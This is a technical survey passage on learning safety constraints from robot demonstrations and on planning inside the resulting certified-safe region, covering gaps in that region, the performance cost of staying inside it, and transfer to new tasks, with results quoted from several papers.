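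In control engineering, the backward reachable set is the set of states from which no control can prevent failure. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal form of inverse constraint learning, given varied enough expert behaviour, recovers this whole set, not just the failure states. Experts avoid failure states and also the states that inevitably lead to them, so a learner that uses only where experts go cannot distinguish the two. The method of Chou and colleagues can, because it treats the dynamics as a known constraint and learns the obstacle as a separate one. Learning the whole set builds stopping distances into the constraint, but it also makes the constraint depend on the demonstrator's dynamics, since a robot with weaker brakes has a larger backward reachable set.

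Yang and Sibai use the learned set to train a filter that adjusts a controller's commands only when necessary to keep the robot in a set of states it never has to leave. They compare it with a filter trained on the true safety labels. For a robot that can stop instantly, the backward reachable set is just the obstacle, and neither filter allowed a collision. For an inverted pendulum, the filter trained on learned labels failed in 0.2% of runs and the one trained on true labels in 0.6%. For a car with a fixed speed, the collision rate was 1.8% with the learned labels and 0.3% with the true labels.

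The gap was much larger for a quadrotor that had to recover from a steep tilt without hitting the ground, where the rate was 17.1% with learned labels and 1.5% with true ones. Part of the gap came from a training shortcut, which was to retrain the filter only in the last round. When Yang and Sibai retrained it in every round, the rate with learned labels fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels.

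## When does the region contain no path from start to goal?

Even with a perfect map of the certified-safe region G, a planner may find no certified path. The start or the goal may lie outside G, or they may lie in disconnected parts of G. G may also contain a continuous route that the robot can't follow because of its dynamics, its motor limits or a deadline. The remedy depends on the cause, since a new demonstration can close a gap in G but doesn't change the robot's dynamics or motor limits.

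### Endpoints, gaps and motion limits

Suppose the robot in variant A of the running example starts at the ambiguous state (5, 7). If it has broken no constraint there, the learner can rule out every h above 7. Chou and colleagues make this kind of update in their paper on uncertainty-aware planning by adding the safe state as a condition on θ. Every state with y = 7 or higher then joins G, and the robot can leave. A goal at (5, 7) provides no such evidence, because the robot has not been there. No certified plan can end at that goal, so the user must either change it or confirm that it is safe.

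In variant C, G contains no path from start to goal. The start (2, 7) and the goal (8, 7) are both certified, but any route between them must cross the line x = 5. The known wall blocks that line from y = 0 to y = 3, and the tallest consistent box covers the rest of it up to the robot's limit of 9. No state on the line is certified, so G splits into two separate pieces.

The size of G is a poor guide to whether it has gaps. Between x = 2 and x = 8, the two pieces in variant C make up two-thirds of the area, yet no path joins them. Variant B's second demonstration would connect them by adding only the line y = 9, which has no area. The coverage figures that Chou and colleagues report for their experiments compare volumes, so they can't show whether a planner could get from one side of G to the other.

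G has no gap if every candidate safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because an intersection of convex sets is also convex. Limits on speed or tilt give convex sets, since every speed between two certified speeds is also certified. Obstacles make the safe set non-convex, so they can create a gap. The geometry of an arm can also create one, because the permitted hand positions may form a single box while the joint angles that reach them fall into separate groups, such as elbow up and elbow down.

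In variant A, G is connected, but the shortest certified route for the new task runs under the box and is about 10.9 units long. A robot that moves at 1 unit per second and must arrive within 10 seconds therefore has no certified plan, although the straight line would take only 6 seconds. If the unknown constraint also limits the controls, a certified-safe planner can use only as much force as the demonstrations certify. Chou and colleagues describe a case in which a quadrotor carrying a payload cannot satisfy every candidate constraint and still reach its goal within the 30 time steps allowed.

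To tell whether planning failed because of a gap in G or because of the robot's motion limits, one can plan again as if the robot could move in any direction for any length of time. If the planner then finds a route, the motion limits caused the failure. Otherwise, G probably has a gap, though a planner that samples states at random can miss a narrow route.

None of these failures means the task is impossible. In variant C, the robot could safely complete the task by passing over the box whenever h is 9 or less, which has probability 4/5, but a certified-safe planner refuses the task whatever h is.

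### Why a demonstrated task always has a certified path

If someone has demonstrated a task, G always contains a path for it. Every θ in the consistent set F must mark the demonstrated states safe, so all of those states lie in G. The demonstration also obeys the known constraints and runs from the required start to the required goal. It is therefore a certified plan itself, and the cheapest certified plan can cost no more. Write c* for the lowest cost possible under the true constraint, c_G for the lowest cost of a certified plan, and c(ξ) for the cost of the demonstration. Then

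c* ≤ c_G ≤ c(ξ).

The first inequality holds because G lies inside the true safe set, so the demonstrator could have used any certified plan. If the demonstration is globally optimal, all three costs are equal, and restricting the planner to G does not raise the optimal cost on that task. If the demonstration is only locally optimal, the planner may find a plan with a lower cost than the demonstration.

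The result holds even for a poor demonstrator, as long as they obeyed the constraint. When Chou and colleagues relax the KKT conditions for imperfect demonstrations, they turn the optimality conditions into penalties but still require every demonstrated state to be safe. Repeating the demonstration exactly is safe even if the parameterization is wrong, because the demonstrator has already travelled that path. But the planner may choose a different certified path with a lower objective value, and the safety of that path depends on the parameterization.

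The known constraints must also stay the same. In variant C, the new wall blocks the demonstrated route from (2, 4) to (8, 4), and G no longer contains a path even for that pair. A robot with weaker motors or less time than the demonstrator may also have no feasible path in G.

Safety margins can also rule out a demonstration. If the planner requires every point within a distance r of its path to be certified, it must reject the demonstrated path in variant A, which touches the corners of the box. It can still pass slightly lower down, at a slightly higher cost, but it would find no path through a passage less than 2r wide. In variant B, the demonstrated run along y = 9 has ambiguous states directly below it, so a planner with any margin must reject it and send the robot under the box. Checking the straight lines between waypoints can also rule out demonstrations. In the 2018 experiments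 where only the waypoints had to be safe, a planner that checked these lines would reject some of the demonstrations it had learned from.

### What the learner can certify without assuming a shape

Away from the demonstrated tracks, G depends on what the learner assumes about the constraint. The 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues includes a method that assumes almost nothing. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a label O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The data impose two conditions:

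- the labels along each demonstration must add up to 0;
- the labels along each lower-cost path that the demonstrator did not take must add up to at least 1.

Suppose the learner labels every unvisited cell unsafe. The demonstrations contain only visited cells, so their labels add up to 0. Each lower-cost path must contain at least one truly unsafe cell, or the demonstrator would have taken it. No demonstrator entered that cell, so the learner labels it unsafe and the path's total is at least 1. The labelling therefore satisfies both conditions, so no unvisited cell is safe under every consistent labelling, and G consists of only the visited cells.

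Evidence about lower-cost paths therefore never enlarges G on a grid, as the counts from the five-by-five example show. With only the safe cells as evidence, the learner can label each unvisited cell safe or unsafe, so n unvisited cells leave 2ⁿ candidates, and the last column of the table follows from this.

| Demonstrations | Candidates, using safe cells only | Candidates, also using lower-cost paths | Certified-safe cells |
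|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 | 7 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 | 13 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 | 17 |

After four demonstrations, the lower-cost paths had eliminated 253 of the 256 remaining candidates. This only helped certify cells as unsafe and added none to the certified-safe region.

Seventeen cells out of 25 is good coverage only because the grid is so small. A grid for a seven-jointed arm, with ten cells per joint, would have 10 million cells. Five demonstrations of 100 states each would visit at most 500 of them, or one in 20,000.

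A planner on a grid can still depart slightly from the demonstrations by moving around within a cell or switching between two tracks that share a cell or pass through neighbouring cells. This assumes that no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. As the cells get smaller, the certified region shrinks towards the tracks.

Telling the learner only which obstacle shapes are likely doesn't help it certify anything beyond the visited cells, because a preference ranks the candidate obstacles without ruling any out. Chou and colleagues also tried a version that prefers smooth obstacles, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same label. It recovered a U-shaped obstacle with no errors, but they give no guarantee for it.

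A parameterization does rule out candidates, and it gives a certified-safe planner almost all of its ability to leave the demonstrated tracks. Without the one-box assumption in variant A, only the demonstrated track is certified, so the new task fails immediately because its start at (2, 7) is not in G. With the assumption, G also includes everything to the left and right of the box and the whole passage underneath.

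In their 2020 paper on uncertain costs, Chou and colleagues describe two demonstrations that go around a box. If the learner assumes no shape, two separate horizontal lines could explain both paths. If it assumes one box, the demonstrations determine the obstacle completely, and G is the entire true safe set.

This makes it hard for G to be both large and trustworthy. Assuming a single box makes G large, but that assumption also let the planner drive through an unseen crate. Allowing for one extra box prevents this but shrinks G back to the demonstrated states.

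### Two documented collapses

A parameterization helps only if the demonstrations reveal enough about its parameters. The same paper describes two cases in which the certified regions collapse even though the learner assumes a box. In both, a point moves in a plane by at most one unit per step.

One is the earlier example in which the learner assumes only local optimality, so a line of zero thickness could explain both demonstrations. Chou and colleagues report that the learner then certifies no volume as safe or unsafe. The line explains why no volume is certified unsafe, since it leaves nearly every state safe, but it doesn't by itself explain why none is certified safe. A state is excluded from G only if some consistent obstacle covers it, and a line covers no area. Larger boxes would have to cover the excluded states, and the explanation includes none.

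Assuming local instead of global optimality doesn't always shrink G. In variant A, it adds boxes with tops between y = 3 and y = 5, but the tallest box still reaches y = 10 and covers them, so G is unchanged and only the certified-unsafe region disappears. Assuming local optimality makes certified planning harder only if it adds boxes that cover states no other candidate covered.

The other is the earlier case of two cost weights that may be negative. The demonstrator minimises

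c(ξ) = Σ [γ₁(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)² + γ₂(yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)²],

but the learner knows only that each weight lies between −5 and 5. If both are −1, the demonstrator prefers long paths and no obstacle is needed to explain the detours. The KKT multipliers for the unknown constraint can then all be zero, so the conditions say nothing about the box except that it must not cover a demonstrated state. A small box could sit on any other state, which means the learner can certify no more than it could on a grid.

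Chou and colleagues report that both certified regions are empty in this case. Strictly, G still contains the demonstrated states, because the KKT conditions require them to be safe. "Empty" must therefore mean that G has no volume, and the result for demonstrated tasks still holds.

The twenty-weight cost function, which allowed full recovery from the same demonstrations, is a weighted sum of even powers of the horizontal and vertical steps, from the 2nd to the 20th. Each weight lies between 0.001 and 5, so every term penalises movement, and the detours in the demonstrations must be due to an obstacle. Without the lower limit, all the weights could be zero, in which case every path would cost the same and the detours would need no explanation. In their quadrotor experiment, Chou and colleagues similarly kept every unknown weight between 0.01 and 3.

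Restrictive dynamics can also make a demonstration less informative. The 2018 paper proves that the learner can find a lower-cost alternative only if the dynamics allow at least one demonstrated waypoint to move. If only one sequence of controls leads from start to goal, the demonstrator had no choice of route, and the route shows only that its own states are safe. A robot with little freedom of movement therefore learns less from each demonstration and has fewer ways to use the region it certifies.

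### How often does certified planning fail?

In the introduction to their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues write that planning guaranteed-safe trajectories is "impossible in most realistic scenarios" because the set of possible constraints is so large. Their example is a robot arm in a cluttered home, where nobody can guarantee that a trajectory is safe unless the demonstrations touch every one of the many constraints.

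The example is persuasive if the number of obstacles is unknown. An object that no demonstrator had to avoid could then be anywhere the demonstrators didn't go, like the spare box. But the conclusion is too strong even for the cluttered home, because the arm could still repeat any demonstrated task. A home robot might also be given the positions of its larger furniture in advance, which would leave fewer constraints to learn.

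The experiments in the same paper give mixed evidence. In a maze, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their sizes, which left 30 unknown parameters. A certified-safe planner still found a route, though with a high path cost. The quadrotor with a payload had no certified plan within its time limit.

In a third experiment, Chou and colleagues used one demonstration of a point moving on a plane with a curved constraint. They drew 100 candidate constraints from the belief and ran a planner that looks for the route that violates the fewest. The route it returned violated one of the 100, which suggests that G contained no path, although the planner may have missed one. That route was safe under the true constraint, so a certified-safe planner would have rejected a workable plan.

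These three tasks each have a single start and goal, and they come from a paper written to present an alternative to certified planning. In the 2020 paper on uncertain costs, certified-safe planners succeeded on new tasks in two experiments with a robot arm and one with a quadrotor, but the demonstrations were unusually informative. In both arm experiments, the demonstrations completely determined the true safe set.

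Neither these two papers nor the 2018 paper reports a failure rate over many start and goal pairs, so "most realistic scenarios" is a judgement that nobody in this line of work has yet backed with a measurement. A useful study would have to separate the causes of failure and exclude tasks that are impossible under the true constraint.

It would also have to cover many layouts, because a single passage can change the result greatly. Suppose we draw starts and goals at random from the certified states between x = 2 and x = 8 in the running example, ignoring the robot's motion limits. Every pair has a certified path in variant A, but half have none in variant C, because the wall closes the passage under the box and their start and goal lie on opposite sides. For those pairs, the box reaches above y = 9 with probability 1/5, and then no planner could have found a safe route.

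## How much task performance is lost by staying inside?

When the certified-safe region G contains a path, the performance lost by staying inside it is c_G − c*, where c_G is the lowest cost of any certified plan and c* is the lowest cost of any plan that the true constraint allows.

This gap can't grow as data arrive, provided the parameterization stays the same. G then never shrinks, so every plan certified earlier is still available and the best certified plan can't get worse. The other term, c*, doesn't depend on the data.

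This argument applies to the true minimum, so a planner that samples at random or stops at a local optimum may still return a worse plan after a new demonstration. If the new demonstration forces the learner to add a box, G can shrink and c_G can rise.

### The price in the running example

The robot has to get from (2, 7) to (8, 7), a straight-line distance of 6.00. In variant A, the top of the box, h, may be as high as 10, so the certified route runs through the lower corners at (4, 3) and (6, 3) and has length 2 + 2√20, or 10.94. In variant B, the robot can go over the box along the certified line y = 9, through (4, 9) and (6, 9), and the route has length 2 + 2√8, or 7.66.

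A lower second demonstration would have shortened the route more. If that demonstration runs straight over the box at height k, with k between 7 and 9, the shortest certified route has length 2 + 2√(4 + (k − 7)²).

| Second demonstration | Possible values of h | Cheapest certified route | Length | Excess over the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (variant A) | 5 to 10 | under the box | 10.94 | 82% |
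| Along y = 9 (variant B) | 5 to 9 | over, at y = 9 | 7.66 | 28% |
| Along y = 8 | 5 to 8 | over, at y = 8 | 6.47 | 8% |
| Along y = 7 | 5 to 7 | the straight line | 6.00 | none |

The straight line is the right baseline only if h is 7 or less. In variant A, the certified plan is then 4.94 longer than necessary. If h is 8, the best safe route has length 6.47 and the loss is 4.47. If h is above 9, there is no way over the box, so the certified route is optimal and the loss is zero. Averaged over the belief, the loss is 3.72 in variant A and 1.36 in variant B.

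Some demonstrations rule out candidates without improving the certified route. Suppose the second demonstrator travels from (2, 5) to (8, 5) and goes under the box. The route over the top would be shorter if h were below 7, so h must be at least 7. This rules out two-fifths of the candidates in variant A, but the tallest box remains, so G and the certified route don't change. A certified-safe planner can improve its route only with evidence that some ambiguous state is safe.

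In variant A, the certified route is the best route for the worst candidate, h = 10. In other problems, it may not be the best route for any candidate. Suppose a wall has two doors, and the data show that exactly one is blocked but not which. Neither door is certified, so a certified-safe planner must send the robot around the wall, because its plan has to be safe under both candidates. That route is longer than going through the open door, whichever door that is.

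### The quadrotor maze

The only direct measurement of this loss on a robot with complicated dynamics comes from the 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, in which Chou and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying from the bottom of a maze to the top. The maze contained the five obstacles of uncertain size, which account for the 30 unknown parameters, and others that were known in advance. The quadrotor's LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, could detect obstacles within two metres. The planner minimized control effort, the sum of the squared control inputs over the flight.

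Chou and colleagues compared three ways of flying the maze, and drew the true obstacles uniformly from F.

| Planner | Treatment of ambiguous states | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certified-safe | avoids all of them | 6.29 |
| Belief-based policy | weighs cost against the probability of a blockage, and replans | 1.28 ± 0.27 |
| Optimistic frontier planner | treats unknown space as free, and replans | 5.51 ± 1.65 |

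The certified-safe planner always uses the same effort because the robot flies the same trajectory wherever the obstacles turn out to be. That trajectory took 4.9 times as much effort as the belief-based policy did on average. The difference in distance was probably smaller, because effort is a sum of squares. A robot that flies twice as far in the same time, starting and ending at rest, needs about four times the effort.

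Most of the difference seems to come from one gap. The belief-based plan first goes right and climbs high enough to clear every possible version of one uncertain obstacle, which lets the quadrotor keep its speed up. A certified-safe planner could do the same. The belief-based plan then goes through a gap between a second uncertain obstacle and a known one below it. The uncertain obstacle is unlikely to extend low enough to close the gap, but it might, so the certified-safe planner can't go through. As in variant A, uncertainty about one edge of a box forces a long detour.

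The belief-based policy included plans for a partly or completely blocked gap, and its average cost includes the flights that met one. Those flights can rarely have had a high cost. If 0.27 is the standard deviation, as it is for the corresponding figures in the paper's other quadrotor experiment, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality implies that fewer than 0.3% of flights had a cost as high as the certified plan's.

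The optimistic planner divides the edge of the explored space into intermediate goals and heads for whichever appears to offer the lowest-cost route. This led it into an opening between two known obstacles that looked like a direct way to the goal. One demonstration had revealed an obstacle that probably blocks that opening, so the quadrotor often wasted effort going in and turning back. On average, the optimistic planner's cost was only 12% lower than the certified-safe planner's, and at one standard deviation above its average, its cost (7.16) was higher. Ignoring the uncertainty therefore recovered very little of the performance lost to certification.

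Chou and colleagues also required the belief-based policy to be able to see each ambiguous state in advance and brake before reaching it. Under its simplified model of the dynamics it never collided either, so avoiding collisions does not explain the gap between 6.29 and 1.28. The belief-based policy could also use the LiDAR, whereas the certified-safe planner fixed its whole route before take-off. If the certified-safe planner had replanned in flight, each scan would have added states to G, and by the monotonicity argument the cost of its remaining route could only have fallen. Nobody has reported how much of the gap replanning would close.

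The experiment covers one maze with one start and one goal. The test obstacles came from the same distribution that the winning policy used to plan. If real obstacles were larger than a uniform belief suggests, the gap would be blocked more often and the policy's average cost would rise. The certified cost would stay at 6.29 under any distribution over obstacles in F.

### Returns inside a convex safe set

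A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy that maximises its return, the total reward it collects. The loss from staying inside a certified set, called regret, is the best return of any truly safe policy minus the best return of any certified one. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* defines its certified set as mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours and proves that this regret tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate.

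The proof describes each policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as time spent speeding. If the constraints are upper limits on weighted sums of these totals, the safe policies form a solid with flat faces. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the totals, at least one corner is optimal. Once a demonstrator with that reward reveals such a corner, the regret for that reward is zero. The proof assumes that new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, so any corner needed for a new reward will eventually be demonstrated.

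The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of corners. If N corners are equally likely to be the best one, the probability that the corner for a new reward is still missing after k demonstrations is (1 − 1/N)ᵏ. With 20 corners, this falls below 5% within 60 demonstrations, but with 200 corners it takes about 600. The number of corners can be on the order of n^(d/2) for n constraints and an even number d of features. Ten constraints would then give about 100 corners with four features and about 10,000 with eight. In a simple single-state test, the method needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference.

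A second theorem covers imperfect demonstrators, who choose better policies more often but not always. Regret again approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows, but the theorem's bound on how many are enough is too large to be useful in practice. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts 10% less than the one before) and a rationality parameter of 1, the bound exceeds 10¹⁷ demonstrations.

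The first experiments used 100 random ten-by-ten grids, where the agent collected reward in 20 goal cells and had to limit its visits to ten other cells. The certified policies were always safe, and their return approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. The paper compared them with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward function to the demonstrations and has to express the constraints as penalties. None of these versions learned safe policies, even the one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

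A much simpler baseline, which stored the demonstrated policies and chose the one with the highest return for each new reward, did exactly as well as planning over the certified set. They matched because the certified set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, so its corners are demonstrations, and a weighted-sum reward is always highest at a corner. On these grids, certifying the mixtures therefore proved many more policies safe but did not increase return.

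The second test was a simulated four-way intersection, with limits on speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. The safety standard was weaker than in motion planning because it allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps. The certified set used only these four features, so it could include any policy whose four totals matched those of some mixture of demonstrations, even if the driving looked different. With about 200 demonstrations, the certified policies achieved high returns, and whenever the search found a policy in the set, that policy was safe.

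With fewer demonstrations, the search sometimes found nothing, and the car fell back on a controller that waits in front of the intersection, which is safe but has a return of zero. Perfect copies of the demonstrated policies did better than the certified policies on the tasks the demonstrations came from. Since the certified set contains essentially all of the demonstrated policies, this part of the loss comes from the optimiser, which relies on random exploration and has difficulty finding a small region, and not from the restriction to the set. Inverse reinforcement learning achieved decent returns and usually avoided crashes, but it violated the speed limit and the following distance when they conflicted with the reward.

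*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes the convex hull method as unsuitable for its test environments and instead uses a decision tree, which defines the safe set using only the most informative features.

### Acting on one estimate

Many newer methods fit one estimate of what is safe and let the agent pursue reward subject to it. They don't keep the whole consistent set or certify anything. The agent loses return if the estimate is too strict and breaks the constraint if it is too lax.

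*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents one example, SafeQIL. A neural network estimates how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations. The agent receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states, and a penalty increasingly replaces that reward as states become less familiar. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than a demonstrated action in a matched state.

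Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each, none of which broke a constraint. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average safety cost, which is zero for a perfectly safe run. SAC is a standard learner that ignores the constraints, and VICRL infers a distribution over constraints from the demonstrations.

| Task | Human demonstrators | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC |
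|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (reach goals among hazards) | 11.39 / 0 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 27.47 / 49.15 |
| PointCircle2 (circle within boundaries) | 24.28 / 0 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 58.81 / 392.20 |
| CarButton1 (press buttons) | 14.11 / 0 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −14.12 / 34.65 | 19.49 / 299.27 |
| CarPush2 (push an object) | 7.46 / 0 | −0.62 / 57.20 | −9.05 / 55.80 | 1.50 / 245.36 |

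SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 92% compared with SAC, but it earned less reward on every task. On PointGoal1, it kept about a fifth of SAC's reward. On three of the four tasks, SafeQIL earned less reward than the demonstrators and was also less safe. A certified-safe plan for a demonstrated task avoids losing either reward or safety relative to the demonstrators, but it needs a correct model of the dynamics and a correct family of constraint shapes, neither of which SafeQIL has.

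The results also vary between training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros used three random seeds, and on CarButton1 the standard deviation of SafeQIL's safety cost (72.96) was larger than its average. When they removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar actions, the average safety cost on PointGoal1 fell from 34.22 to 29.02, but its standard deviation rose from 2.71 to 14.03. The limit seems to make training more consistent, but there is no sign that it makes the average policy safer.

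Their earlier method, SCOPIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*), maximises reward while keeping the agent's behaviour within a distance δ of the demonstrator's, without estimating the constraint. The distance compares how often each visits each state and takes each action. If δ is zero, the agent has to copy the demonstrator and neither gains nor loses reward. A larger δ lets the agent earn more reward, but also violate the constraint, because the distance doesn't distinguish harmless departures from dangerous ones.

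*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* estimates the constraint with a neural network. Its method, CF-KKT, also learns the dynamics from the demonstrations and uses the learned dynamics to simulate reward-improving trajectories, which it treats as violations. The paper mainly compares CF-KKT with ICSDICE, which learns from both the demonstrations and a second set of recordings that may contain violations.

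In four simulated mazes, a planner found routes through the space that each method marked as safe, and a simple controller followed them. The table gives the average return (less negative is better), followed by the share of time steps that broke the true constraint.

| Maze | Planner that knows the true constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2 / 1.8% | −45.8 / 17.4% | −55.6 / 4.2% |
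| Wide | −70.2 / 3.2% | −63.4 / 20.0% | −68.5 / 8.5% |
| Disk | −48.5 / 0% | −47.1 / 14.0% | −48.3 / 8.0% |
| Zigzag | −68.3 / 6.0% | −56.4 / 20.9% | −62.4 / 9.3% |

Both learned constraints gave higher returns than the true one in every maze. Their loss, as defined for certified planning, is therefore negative, which no safe planner can achieve. The returns were probably higher because the routes cut through forbidden space, since the method with more violations had the higher return each time. For CF-KKT, the gain is within the variation between seeds in three of the mazes but is clear in Zigzag. Returns from methods without a certificate are therefore hard to interpret unless violations are reported with them. Even the planner given the true constraint violated it in three mazes, because the controller clipped corners.

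The same paper also reports tests on simulated walking and running robots in episodes of 1,000 steps. CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks. On one task with a four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 steps per episode with ICSDICE to 2.8 with CF-KKT, and return fell by 10%. On another, in which an obstacle blocks the robot's way, violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3 while return rose by 8%. Some of the return ICSDICE lost on that task was therefore due to its less accurate estimate and did not make the robot safer.

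## Does the region serve start and goal pairs that nobody demonstrated?

The certified-safe region G can serve new tasks because it describes the surroundings, not the task. A new start, goal or cost doesn't change the evidence about θ, so every state in G stays certified. The planner may connect any two states in G and minimise any cost, as long as the whole route stays in G.

A penalty learned from the same data does not transfer in this way. Chou and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2019 using a grid of three rows and eight columns. The demonstrator starts in the bottom row, directly below the goal in the top row. Every cell in the middle row except the leftmost is forbidden, so the demonstrator takes ten steps around the left end. If each step costs 1, penalties ranging from 3 to 9 across the forbidden cells explain this choice, because every shortcut then has a total cost of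 11. But a robot that starts in the bottom right corner needs 13 steps to reach the goal around the left end. Cutting through the forbidden cell at the right end takes five steps plus a penalty of 3, for a total cost of 8, so the robot takes the forbidden route.

In a second, two-dimensional example, the learner was even given the obstacle's exact outline and had to find only the penalty for each time step spent inside it. A penalty of 0.15 reproduced both demonstrations, but routes planned between other starts and goals cut through the obstacle.

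When Chou and colleagues learn the grid's constraint directly, the robot avoids the forbidden cells even when it begins at the new start. This does not show that G transfers. On a grid with no assumed shape, only visited cells are certified safe, and no demonstrator visited the bottom right corner, so a certified-safe planner would reject the new start. The robot's route was safe because the demonstration had certified all seven forbidden cells as unsafe, but a learner can't normally tell that it has found every forbidden cell.

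### Joining demonstrations

Even without an assumed shape, G can serve some new pairs. If two demonstrations cross, the robot can follow one as far as the crossing and then switch to the other. Suppose that in variant A of the running example, a second demonstrator goes straight up from (3, 0) to (3, 8), crossing the first path at (3, 3.5). Nobody has demonstrated a route from (3, 8) to (8, 4), but the robot can go down the second path to the crossing and then follow the first path to its goal. Every state on this route is certified because a demonstrator has been there.

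The number of new pairs grows faster than the number of demonstrations. If n demonstrations form a connected network and the robot can follow them in both directions, their 2n endpoints make n(2n − 1) pairs, of which only n were demonstrated. Five demonstrations give 45 pairs, 40 of them new. Any point along the paths can also serve as a start or goal.

A joined route may be longer than necessary. The one from (3, 8) to (8, 4) has length 9.85. With the one-box assumption, the robot can leave the demonstrated paths and head straight for the corner of the box at (4, 3), which shortens the route to 9.34.

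For a robot with momentum, two paths that cross on a map might not share a state, because the state includes velocity. At the crossing, (3, 3.5), the robot has to turn from moving straight down to moving right and slightly down. If it travels at 1 unit per second and can change its velocity by at most 1 unit per second each second, the turn takes just over a second, during which it leaves both paths. It could instead stop at the crossing and set off again, which adds one second. Stopping works only if the constraint doesn't restrict speed and the robot can stand still.

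Two recorded trajectories can be joined directly only if they share a full state, including velocity. The robot can then switch from one demonstrator's controls to the other's, provided the dynamics don't change over time. Recorded states rarely match exactly, so the planner usually has to find a short connecting motion. Every state on that motion must also be certified, which usually requires a parameterization.

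Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *ABC-LMPC*, build a controller around such connecting motions. The controller uses model predictive control, in which a robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The robot is given its constraints and a model of its dynamics that includes random disturbances. Its "safe set" contains the states that earlier successful runs could have passed through on the way to the goal. Each plan may leave this set but must end inside it under any disturbances in the model, so that the robot always has a known way to finish the task from there.

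For a new goal, the controller reuses only earlier runs that were certain to reach that goal on the way to the old one, and it keeps only the part of each run that leads to the new goal. The new goal must be a set of states in which the robot can remain, so a run that passes through the right place at full speed doesn't count.

To reach new starts, the robot plans excursions, which are sequences of moves that leave the safe set and are certain to return to it. States near the end of an excursion, from which the robot can return within its planning horizon, become permitted starts. Repeated excursions extend the set of permitted starts towards the start the user wants.

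Thananjeyan and colleagues prove that, from one run to the next, the set of permitted starts never shrinks and the expected cost from a given start never rises. Solving the planning problem exactly is usually intractable, so the practical version of their method uses approximations. In three simulated control tasks with random disturbances, this version adapted to a variety of starts and goals.

This safe set contains states from which the robot can finish a task under a known constraint, whereas G contains states certain to satisfy an unknown one. The controller could take G as its known constraint, which would keep every connecting motion and excursion in certified states.

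### The bartender and the urban quadrotor

The two larger experiments in the 2020 paper on uncertain costs are the main tests of certified-safe planning on new tasks. In the first, Chou and colleagues use a seven-jointed arm as a bartender that takes a drink from a cabinet or another bartender and delivers it to a customer at the counter. The arm must keep the drink level, avoid the furniture and stay out of a box-shaped space around the customer, who might find large sweeping movements aggressive. In the second, a quadrotor carries a delicate payload among buildings.

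| | Bartender | Urban quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5, recorded from people in virtual reality | 6, computed by trajectory optimisation |
| Demonstrator's cost | path length in joint angles, known to the learner | sum of squared changes in position and angular velocity, with uncertain weights |
| Unknown parameters | 15: furniture (5), hand tilt (6), customer's space (4) | 23: two buildings (10), tilt (6), angular velocity (6), control limit (1) |
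| Planner for new tasks | CBiRRT | trajectory optimiser |
| Coverage of the true safe set | complete | similar to the sampling method on some simpler limits; the sampling method struggled with positions |

CBiRRT is a sampling-based planner that grows one tree of motions from the start and another from the goal until they meet. Chou and colleagues show examples of new safe trajectories from each planner, but they don't say how many start and goal pairs they tried, how often planning failed, or how the trajectories' costs compared with the lowest possible.

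The bartender experiment is also the easy case, because the learner recovered the whole true safe set. Any start and goal pair that was feasible under the true constraint was also feasible inside G, so it can't show how well a partial region serves new pairs.

Chou and colleagues point out that every safe state can in principle be certified, because some safe, optimal demonstration passes through it. But the number of demonstrations needed may be infinite, and they don't estimate how coverage of new start and goal pairs grows with the first few demonstrations.

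A related study, *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020), tested many new routes, but with a weaker standard of safety. Its demonstrator sees only what is in the line of sight, like a medical team entering an unfamiliar house, and may walk into a dead end, so the recorded path need not be even locally optimal. The learner searches for an arrangement of walls that leaves a proposed path clear and also explains the demonstrator's route. If it finds one, the proposed path is "possibly safe". If it proves that none exists, the path is certainly unsafe.

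In each of 50 trials, Knuth and colleagues tested 100 proposed paths through a simulated house. On average, 64.04 were certainly unsafe, 22.40 were undecided and 13.56 were possibly safe. Only 4.68 of the possibly safe paths, about a third, were actually safe. When certified planning fails, the fallback avoids only what is certainly forbidden, and these results illustrate how little protection that gives.

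They also planned routes between 5,000 random start and goal pairs. They repeated this test as they sampled more possible environments based on the evidence from two demonstrations. Each route crossed as few of the sampled obstacles as possible, and the share of routes that were truly safe tended to rise with the number of samples. The same test would suit certified planning, where the main result would be the share of pairs that have a certified path.

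### A robot with different dynamics

To transfer a constraint to another robot, the learner must express it in quantities that both robots share. A limit on where a hand may go applies to any arm, but a limit on joint angles may not apply to an arm with different joints. The robot in the running example is a point, so a wider robot would also need a margin around the box.

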